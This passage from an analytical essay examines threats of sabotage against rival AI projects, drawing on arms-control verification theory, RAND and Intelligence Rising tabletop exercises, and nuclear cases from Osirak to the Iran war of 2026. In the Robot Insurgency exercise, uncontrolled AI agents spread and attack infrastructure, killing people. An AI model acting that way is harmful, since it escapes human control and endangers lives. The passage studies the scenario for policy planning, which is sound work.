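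The methods that rely on people may also get weaker. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom could have told an inspector about a violation. But Scher expects AI systems to be doing much or perhaps all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A project would therefore have fewer potential informants as it approached an intelligence recursion, though it would still need some people to manage it and maintain the data centre.

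Scher suggests that inspectors could compensate by reviewing the training on large clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might make discoveries on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit them, and most large clusters would be under inspection. These reviews would not catch a team that had enough chips of its own.

### When inspectors could also choose targets

States often refuse inspections even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving aside a small discount for future payoffs, the first state will keep a deal only if

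[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort soon succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects it. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the monitor can offer all of it as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheat gains from success, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect from cheating, so a larger gain from success requires better monitoring.

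But monitoring can reveal too much. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it, and if they learn enough, their state would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough access to expose cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Superintelligence might make cheating extremely tempting, so the prospects for an AI deal depend heavily on how close inspections can come to revealing only compliance.

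By 1996, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used the inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of guilt, which contributed to the war in 2003.

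A standing threat of sabotage would affect both sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A harsher penalty can deter cheating even when the chance of detection is lower, so inspectors would not need to see as much. But a state with sabotage units ready could make more use of what inspectors saw, so the other state could safely show them less.

Which effect is larger depends on what the threatening state already knows. As Harack and colleagues point out, an inspection gives away nothing if spies have already learned everything it would reveal. A threat should therefore do little harm to inspections that only count the chips in well-known commercial data centres. It would do much more harm to the inspections countries would need to close the largest gaps in verification, such as a search for undeclared military chips or a close examination of a site's equipment and security.

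Engineers can make some inspections less revealing. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, relied on a sensor at a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without disclosing the technical details of the others. Harack and colleagues propose a digital counterpart:

1. Trusted equipment in a data centre makes a short fingerprint of the code and data that the computers use.
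2. The owner later sends the code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprint, and test whether it breaks the rules.
4. The inspecting country learns only the result.

Such a system could protect trade secrets and conceal how advanced each country's AI was. It would do much less to protect a data centre from physical attack, because an attacker may need only the address. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors might monitor movable data centres whose exact location stays secret. But a government that relied on sabotage would have to reject hidden locations for the projects that worried it most.

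The owner may also suspect that the monitoring equipment is a means of sabotage. Half of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include switches that could disable chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any device that both verifies and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use for enforcement. Countries could also leave inspections to a third party that reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would then have to trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out of its teams, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do.

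### Why dual-use technology is hard to limit

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Almost every weapon has some civilian relative, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) found that states could limit some much more easily than others. It compared 24 technologies by how easily outsiders could tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely each was used. Warships are easy to recognise, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit them without inspections. Civilian and military nuclear work can look alike, but nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so inspectors see few unrelated secrets.

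Arms control agreements almost never emerged for technologies that are in widespread use and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in this "dead zone" and expect attempts to control it to fail. They suggest that states might do better to restrict how others use AI than what they possess, but acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done. This would do little to reassure a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to bring permanent domination.

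Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest against a treaty that bans military AI but permits civilian AI. A limit on all very large training runs would not require inspectors to distinguish between them. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have made armies easier to check by banning all mechanised vehicles, but this would have badly damaged their economies. A cap that affected only a few of the largest AI projects might do less economic harm, although the inspected data centres would still hold many other secrets. A threat aimed only at an intelligence recursion would still require distinguishing forbidden research from ordinary AI services, because both could run on the same chips.

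### How much an alarm is worth

An invented example shows what imperfect monitoring means for a government that is considering sabotage. Suppose that 5 per cent of a rival's large AI projects violate a limit. An intelligence service raises an alarm about 80 per cent of the violating projects, and wrongly about 10 per cent of the innocent ones. Inspectors then visit every project that set off an alarm. They correctly identify 90 per cent of violations and wrongly report one at 5 per cent of innocent projects. With 4,000 projects, the numbers come out like this:

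| | Violating | Innocent | Chance that a project is violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| Projects that set off an alarm | 160 | 380 | About 30% |
| Projects where inspectors also report a violation | 144 | 19 | About 88% |

The alarm seems fairly accurate, yet about 70 per cent of the projects it flags are innocent, because innocent projects far outnumber violations. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would hit 380 innocent ones to stop 160 violations. If it waited for inspections and sabotaged only the projects that failed them, it would hit 19 innocent ones and still stop 144 violations. Waiting weakens the threat to violators only slightly, while an innocent project's risk of sabotage falls from 10 per cent to half a per cent. A clean inspection also lowers the chance that a flagged project is guilty from about 30 per cent to about 4.

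The result depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 1 per cent of projects were violating, an alarm would raise the chance of guilt to about 7 per cent, and an inspection would raise it to about 59 per cent. A threat that deters violations therefore makes each remaining alarm more likely to be false. Governments also have to guess how common violations are, and a hostile government may guess high. According to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence relied almost entirely on presumption when it concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. Iraq was good at hiding things, so analysts were not surprised to find little direct evidence.

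The inspection adds so much here because its errors are independent of the alarm's. It would add much less if both relied on the same informant, or if the same unusual but lawful work caused false positives in both. A government without inspectors could look for a second, independent source of intelligence. If that source were as accurate as the first, a project flagged by both would have about a 77 per cent chance of being guilty, so nearly a quarter of such projects would be innocent.

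The rival might refuse the inspection. If guilty governments refuse twice as often as innocent ones, a refusal after an alarm raises the chance of guilt only from about 30 per cent to about 46 per cent. Iraq's behaviour suggests that innocent governments may refuse quite often when they think inspectors will help someone attack them.

A frightened government might still attack after a single alarm. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is guilty, the sabotage would work, and there is no time to learn more, sabotage looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks that missing a violation would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project. Many people who fear superintelligence would put the ratio far higher. More accurate spying and more time to check would both help. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with ambiguous evidence could ask for an explanation,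 then concentrate its inspections on the suspicious site, and in an extreme case demand that the owner switch off some chips during the investigation. Without an agreement, the rival would have no obligation to do any of this, and the government would have to decide based on its spies' reports.

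## What policy exercises and strategy games show

As far as the public record shows, no government has had to make that decision about a rival's superintelligence project, so researchers ask people to act it out. In a tabletop exercise, a small group takes the roles of officials or companies, hears about an invented crisis and says what it would do. A facilitator leads the discussion and, in some exercises, announces the results of the players' choices. Unlike a mathematical model, in which the choices must be listed in advance, an exercise lets players propose something the designers never considered or ask a question that nobody can answer.

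RAND has run a series of these exercises called Day After AGI and reports on them under the title *Infinite Potential*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential* that American policy will probably develop more through crises than through rules made beforehand, because experts disagree about what AGI is and what it would do. RAND uses games because they are useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter in a problem or how they are related. It mainly wants to learn what officials would need to know and what they would wish they had prepared.

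### Advising an imaginary president

Each RAND exercise is a two-hour meeting of ten to sixteen people. They usually play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. They discuss possible responses to a crisis and recommend one, then hear how the crisis has developed and advise again. The scenario is written in advance and everyone plays the American side, so the exercises can show how advisers reason about China but not how China would respond.

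*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed the threshold to AGI and asks for government support.

The players' advice depended heavily on how much they thought AGI would benefit the first country to get it. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with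 China.

Players often preferred to counter China's progress without sabotage, by helping American companies with investment and looser energy regulation. The same intelligence report led some players towards confrontation and others towards negotiation, so a government's choice between threats and talks could change when its advisers do, even if China does nothing new. Players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Inspectors could help by checking whether China's programme was on schedule, but they could not determine how much power AGI would bring.

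The Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran four times from spring 2025, begins with a huge cyberattack. It hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls and that are still spreading. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

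In every run, the players tried to identify the attacker before choosing a response, because the right response depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
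| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks before the agents spread further | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

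This scenario is not about sabotage of AI projects, but a government whose largest data centre suddenly failed would have a similar problem. When the players did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that anonymous sabotage can deter, but a state that chose covert sabotage to avoid a confrontation might provoke a stronger reaction than it expected. The reaction would probably be milder if the sabotage only delayed an AI project, since the attack in the exercise killed people.

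Players in all four runs also thought it would help to have a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos, too, and saw no contradiction in preparing for both deterrence and cooperation. They had difficulty when they had to choose one within days, without knowing whether China was the attacker.

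### Playing the race to its end

In the game Intelligence Rising, other players do respond. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to twelve players. The players generally knew more about AI than the public does, and included students, AI company staff and people from think tanks.

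The players usually form four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. A turn covers about two years and works roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policies of any kind and decides how to divide its AI research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its choices secret.
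3. The facilitator decides what happens, taking account of each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and sometimes rolling dice.

The game builds towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

Players turned to sabotage readily. Early in the game, they used cyber operations to steal or disrupt research. In "quite a few games", the trailing side attacked late in the game to stop the leader from finishing. In a typical case, China and Tencent would discover that Alphabet was close to success and launch a cyber operation to stop the project or steal the result. Some attacks were physical, and China was especially likely to use force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In a few games, players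 used nuclear weapons.

This fits the prediction behind MAIM that states will not let a rival reach superintelligence unopposed. It gives less support to the hope that fear of attack will stop the leader, because in these games the leader carried on until its rival struck. However, a facilitator would find it harder to notice a leader that quietly held back for fear of attack. Military conflict never improved the ending of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy AI quickly.

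The games also offer evidence on whether preparing for sabotage starts an arms race. Large gaps between the two sides in military or cyber strength were destabilising, but building up cyber forces seemed to do more harm than building up conventional ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because teams built up their armies in public and their cyber forces in secret. Players also seemed to think that a cyberattack broke fewer rules than a military one. If governments agree, cyberattacks, the least violent means of sabotage, could also be the most tempting and the hardest for a rival to track.

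### Why agreements came late and broke

The races often led to talks near the end of the game, but these usually failed. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party privately whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a large AI research programme chose to cheat, and the deception sometimes led to cyber or military conflict in the last minutes of play.

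The game holds an American presidential election every four years, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president also usually disrupted earlier commitments. How badly depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Patell and Guest worry that a leader's aims may change before it gets its advantage, and this problem came up in play without anyone having to model it.

In the games that went best, players recognised the danger early, spent years building trust and eventually agreed on a treaty with strong verification. The facilitators came to think that a good ending often requires states to agree that each will keep its independence and values, whoever builds the most powerful AI. Without such an agreement, the side that was behind tended to see the leader's success as a threat to its existence. In some games, a state with a strong safety programme still failed because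 its rival started a conflict to avoid permanent domination.

This is some of the most direct evidence that assurance matters, and it changed the facilitators' views. They live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected Western states. They do not know how to make the winner keep such an agreement. They expect that countries would have to cooperate on designing the AI systems and let others check them, which would expose some of the countries' most sensitive work.

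Cooperation was rare partly because of the rules. The designers made companies pull ahead unless governments act, and they made AI advance faster than they expected at the time. Teams can also win by accumulating power, and a team that breaks its word on the last turn faces no later damage to its reputation. A real government might feel equally free if it were sure that superintelligence would make it dominant forever, but one that had doubts would have to consider what other countries would do next.

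The rules also leave little room for MAIM's gradual escalation. A team can take only two policy actions every two years, so it cannot stop to negotiate after each step. This makes the game a poor test of whether careful escalation would work better than a sudden attack.

### Sabotage that slows but does not stop

David Abecassis of MIRI has seen similar behaviour in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development, but cautions that this is "obviously a limited sample".

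In Intelligence Rising, cutting off the supply of chips had much the same effect. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories, largely to get computing power. This set American and other Western companies back significantly. But disrupting the chip supply generally slowed AI without stopping it, and it increased mistrust.

Tabletop exercises are poor evidence of how much damage real sabotage would do, because the designers and the facilitator decide what an attack achieves. The result mostly reflects their opinion of how easily a country could repair or replace what it lost. The players' reactions are more informative. After being sabotaged, they neither gave up their projects nor found a way to end the attacks. This outcome resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's model more than a MAIM standoff.

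### How far to trust role-play

Exercises are good at revealing options and points of confusion, because these need to come up only once to be useful. A single group that cannot decide whether to mobilise against China or ask it for help has found a gap in a government's plans, even if the group is not typical.

Exercises are much worse at showing how often governments would strike. Even if groups recommended an attack 39 per cent of the time, six in a row would still advise against it about one time in twenty. With 43 groups, a rate of about 7 per cent would give the same odds. Adding players to each group doesn't help as much as adding groups, because people in the same room influence one another. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises on AI-designed viruses that had 119 participants but only ten runs, so they provide ten group decisions.

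Facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, and the findings rest largely on what three facilitators remembered. These three had also helped to design the game, and they exchanged lessons while running it. Phrases like "quite a few games" are therefore impressions, too imprecise to convert into probabilities.

Players differ from leaders in ways that running more games would not fix. A player who orders a strike kills nobody and may want an exciting ending. Real officials would have more time and more intelligence reports, but also careers and allies to protect. The players of Intelligence Rising came mainly from Europe and the United States, and they tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the American government. The facilitators warn that players who felt confident in a role did not necessarily portray it accurately.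 This is a serious weakness for anyone considering sabotage threats, because an American government would need to predict China's reaction above all.

One can sometimes guess the direction of the bias. No team in the 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the dangers of AI, and some worked on them professionally, so one would expect them to be more cautious than most people. Their behaviour suggests that concern about safety may not be enough to stop a team that is about to win, though it is easier to take such risks in a game than in reality.

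Rich Girven of RAND calls the exercises a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people make decisions about AGI. The exercises would be more useful if researchers changed one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can identify the attacker quickly, which would show whether better attribution changes the players' advice.

A similar comparison could test whether threats of sabotage spoil negotiations. Every group would receive the same Chinese offer of mutual inspections, but half, chosen at random, would first learn that China had threatened to disable American data centres. If those groups rejected the offer more often, or asked for different guarantees, the threat would be the likely reason. A third set of groups could hear the threat along with a promise to spare any country that complied. RAND's Breakwater, a game about preventive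 attack published in April 2026, might suit this study because it needs only two players, so it is easier to run many times. To find out whether the results hold when the threat comes from Washington, researchers would need to recruit people who know the Chinese government well.

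## What nuclear history shows

Leaders have already had to decide whether to use sabotage, strikes or inspections against nuclear programs. Since 1941, governments have bombed rivals' nuclear facilities, secretly damaged them, threatened to do either, and signed agreements to limit them, sometimes with the same rival within a few years. The cases are few and each had many causes. But the consequences were real, and for some cases researchers now have the target's records and its scientists' testimony.

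### When states attacked, and what followed

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. An earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and divergent foreign policy interests each made this more likely. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation did not seem to either. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the same data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the theory behind it.

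Fear of the consequences does seem to have influenced some individual decisions, however. According to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the United States held back from bombing Chinese nuclear facilities in the 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994 partly because the military consequences looked too severe. India dropped a plan to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. The two findings are compatible if fear of the consequences seldom keeps states from considering an attack but sometimes stops them at the last moment. If so, a state that relies on the threat of retaliation to protect its AI projects should still expect rivals to plan attacks.

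Of 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids were less effective because attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is also hardest to justify under international law. A government choosing a red line for AI has a similar problem, since sabotage would probably be most effective while the rival's project still looked like ordinary business.

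*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, January 2012) used this record to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested. Neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. An attack was also unlikely to work, because Iran had spread out its facilities and might have secret ones. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes for the first time in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme the next year. The forecast looks wrong, but the theory behind it holds up fairly well, because the open conflict that was missing in 2012 had begun before the attack.

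In two smaller episodes, states attacked Iraq while it was subject to UN inspections. In January 1993 the United States fired missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. Fuhrmann writes that this significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enrichment, and inspections continued for almost six more years. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq much more heavily but seem to have hit only one site with a nuclear purpose. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out until 2002. Limited force may therefore support inspections, while a larger campaign may end them, although Iraq was a defeated country with little ability to retaliate.

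North Korea in 1994 is the best-known case of a threat that ended in a deal. William Perry, then US Secretary of Defense, later said that the US had been prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Under the deal, called the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Supporters of threats and supporters of engagement both cite the eight-year freeze as evidence for their approach, though both have to explain how it ended.

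### Iraq after the Osirak strike

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel first asked France to cancel the sale. When that failed, it leaked alarming stories to the press and hinted at "other actions", as Bennett Ramberg recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Explosions damaged the reactor core in a French port in April 1979, and assassins killed three scientists who worked on the project. France delivered the reactor anyway. On 7 June 1981, before it started operating, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it.

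Israel thus threatened the supplier and bargained with it. Israel and Iraq were formally at war and did not negotiate, so Saddam never had an offer he could accept to save the reactor.

How much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter gathered the estimates below in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. The last column shows how long each rate would take to yield 5 kilograms, the minimum for even a very sophisticated bomb.

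| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a later defender of the raid | 25 kg | Under 3 months |

All of these depend on nobody noticing. Reiter thinks inspectors would have noticed. French technicians were at the site constantly, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. France could then have cut off the fuel. It was also trying to replace the weapons-grade fuel in the contract with a kind Iraq could not have used in a bomb.

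Estimates of the delay differ just as widely. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put it at up to 15 years. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which posed problems it could not solve in time. Reiter finds no substantial delay. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and planned to build 1,000 in secret. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

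The most detailed account is *Revisiting Osirak*, by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who interviewed Iraqi scientists after the 2003 invasion. She found that Iraq's search for a nuclear weapon before the raid was "both directionless and disorganized". She argues that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. A decade later, after much waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

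Reiter would date the start earlier, because Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. In both accounts, the raid made Saddam more determined and the work more secret. If Braut-Hegghammer is also right about the slower technical path, the raid may have both delayed an Iraqi bomb and made one more likely in the end. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* calls this a "preventive war paradox," the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term for an attack that succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

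The raid also made inspections less effective. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who came to run the programme, persuaded Saddam that they should "stay inside and learn how to deceive" their enemies. Inspectors confirmed that the reactor was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere, which is also why American bombers missed much of it in 1991. Ramberg credits the elimination of the rest to inspectors who entered after Iraq's defeat with the authority to destroy what they found.

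A single case can't show that attacks generally have this effect. Braut-Hegghammer herself cautions that Iraq was unusual and a poor guide to other countries, according to a summary in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* (Carpenter and Grufman 2011). Syria, for example, bulldozed the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 and is not known to have built another. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she suggests that the outcome depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state with very little nuclear technology may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state halfway to mastering the technology might rebuild or give up, and one that has mastered it can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent.

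### Iran from Stuxnet to the war of 2026

Iran belonged to the last group by the time it was bombed, but the sabotage began much earlier. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, while Ramberg thinks that cyberattacks on the centrifuges delayed it by only months. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as when Stuxnet struck.

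Talks continued through this period, with long interruptions, and led to the July 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran cut its installed centrifuges by about two thirds, limited its stock to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and accepted very close inspection. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Sabotage may have given the negotiators more time to reach this result, but it is hard to credit sabotage with much more, because the agreement also followed severe sanctions, the election of a more moderate Iranian president and an American decision to accept some enrichment.

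In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions. Fields points out in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the IAEA was certifying at the time that Iran had kept to the agreement's terms. Pauly's work warns about this failure of assurance, in which pressure returns despite compliance. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them in steps.

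Two of the largest steps in Iran's nuclear expansion followed covert attacks. After assassins killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist in November 2020, parliament ordered higher enrichment and less access for inspectors. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, five days after indirect talks with the United States had opened in Vienna. Iran blamed Israel, and within a week it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The timing doesn't prove that Iran would otherwise have held back, but Iranian leaders presented the increase as their answer to the sabotage.

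In March 2025 Trump reportedly gave Iran sixty days to reach a new agreement, and talks began on 12 April. Israel attacked on 13 June, just after the sixty days ran out and the day after the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations. American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June. The CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* (2025) gives the case for acting: Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within a week, it had dismissed an American proposal, and delay seemed to favour it. However, Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* notes that US intelligence did not believe Iran was building a weapon.

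A second series of talks opened on 6 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. So talks were under way, at least on and off, at each of the main attacks:

| Attack | Talks at the time | Inspections afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | On and off: Iran and six powers discussed a fuel swap in autumn 2009 | Continued |
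| Sabotage at Natanz, April 2021 | Yes, in Vienna | Continued, with access that Iran had already reduced |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Yes, with the next meeting due on 15 June | None at the bombed sites, some elsewhere |
| War from 28 February 2026 | Yes, for three weeks | Only at the Bushehr power station |

Supporters of the attacks would say that Iran was using the talks to stall. The American government justified the 2026 strikes by citing Iran's refusal, over three rounds of negotiations, to renounce its nuclear ambitions. But the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the American government also spoke of changing Iran's political system. Nuclear concessions cannot make a government safe if it expects its attacker to try to overthrow it.

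The damage from the 2025 strikes remains disputed. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, the Pentagon later said one to two years, and Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. In October 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites since June 2025. If so, the interruption has lasted longer than the lowest estimate, although fear of more strikes may explain that equally well. News reports also disagree about whether the main nuclear sites were struck again in 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports new strikes on them, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says there have been no major ones since 2025.

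The loss of information is much clearer. Before the attacks, inspectors had measured 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. They have not been able to check on it for about 18 months. A country that sabotages a rival's programme may therefore know less about the danger that remains.

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, it looked as if inspections might return. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war. A week later Grossi expected inspections to go ahead (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but an Iranian spokesman had already denied any new commitment (Press TV, *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision*, 2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

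In November Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected they wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked. In a statement circulated at the IAEA, Iran asked whether the demand for immediate inspections could have any purpose except gathering intelligence for another attack (Lebanon24, 2026). This is almost exactly the fear that Coe and Vaynman's model describes. Iran, Russia and China jointly asked for credible guarantees against further attacks before full inspections resume (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that a country may not suspend an inspection agreement at will. They also have a point about who started the concealment, because Iran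 was already failing to account for undeclared material before June 2025.

In early December the United States and Iran were still at war, with the strait closed and an American naval blockade in place. Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026) reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said those who claim to favour dialogue had attacked Iran three times during talks, but that Iran was still ready to negotiate. Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that his foreign minister told a conference in Doha that diplomacy was possible once Iran was confident the Americans were serious. Repeated attacks have therefore not ended diplomacy, but because of them Iran now wants any agreement to include protection from attack as well as relief from sanctions.

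It is too early to say whether the attacks have made an Iranian bomb more likely. Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) warned that they might. But Eisenstadt's *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (2025) argues that the strikes disrupted a dangerous situation in which Iran was stockpiling enriched uranium, and that they could also help Iranians who would rather keep the option of a bomb than build one. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) adds that other countries may now be more reluctant to start nuclear weapons programs.

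Governments could also learn from nuclear history that it is dangerous to stop just short of a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure as it moved closer to a bomb between 2023 and 2025. Its leaders saw that showing off the programme might invite an attack, so they tried to lower tensions while quietly continuing weapons research, but Iran was attacked anyway. A country with AI systems just short of an intelligence recursion might be in the same position, able to alarm its rivals but not to deter them.

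### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the build-up beside it

The superpowers' treaties of 1972 and 1987 are different because each side could have destroyed the other. In the 1960s both began to build defences against nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 that these defences would only make each side build more missiles to get through them. Kosygin was unconvinced because he thought it plainly right to defend one's own people.

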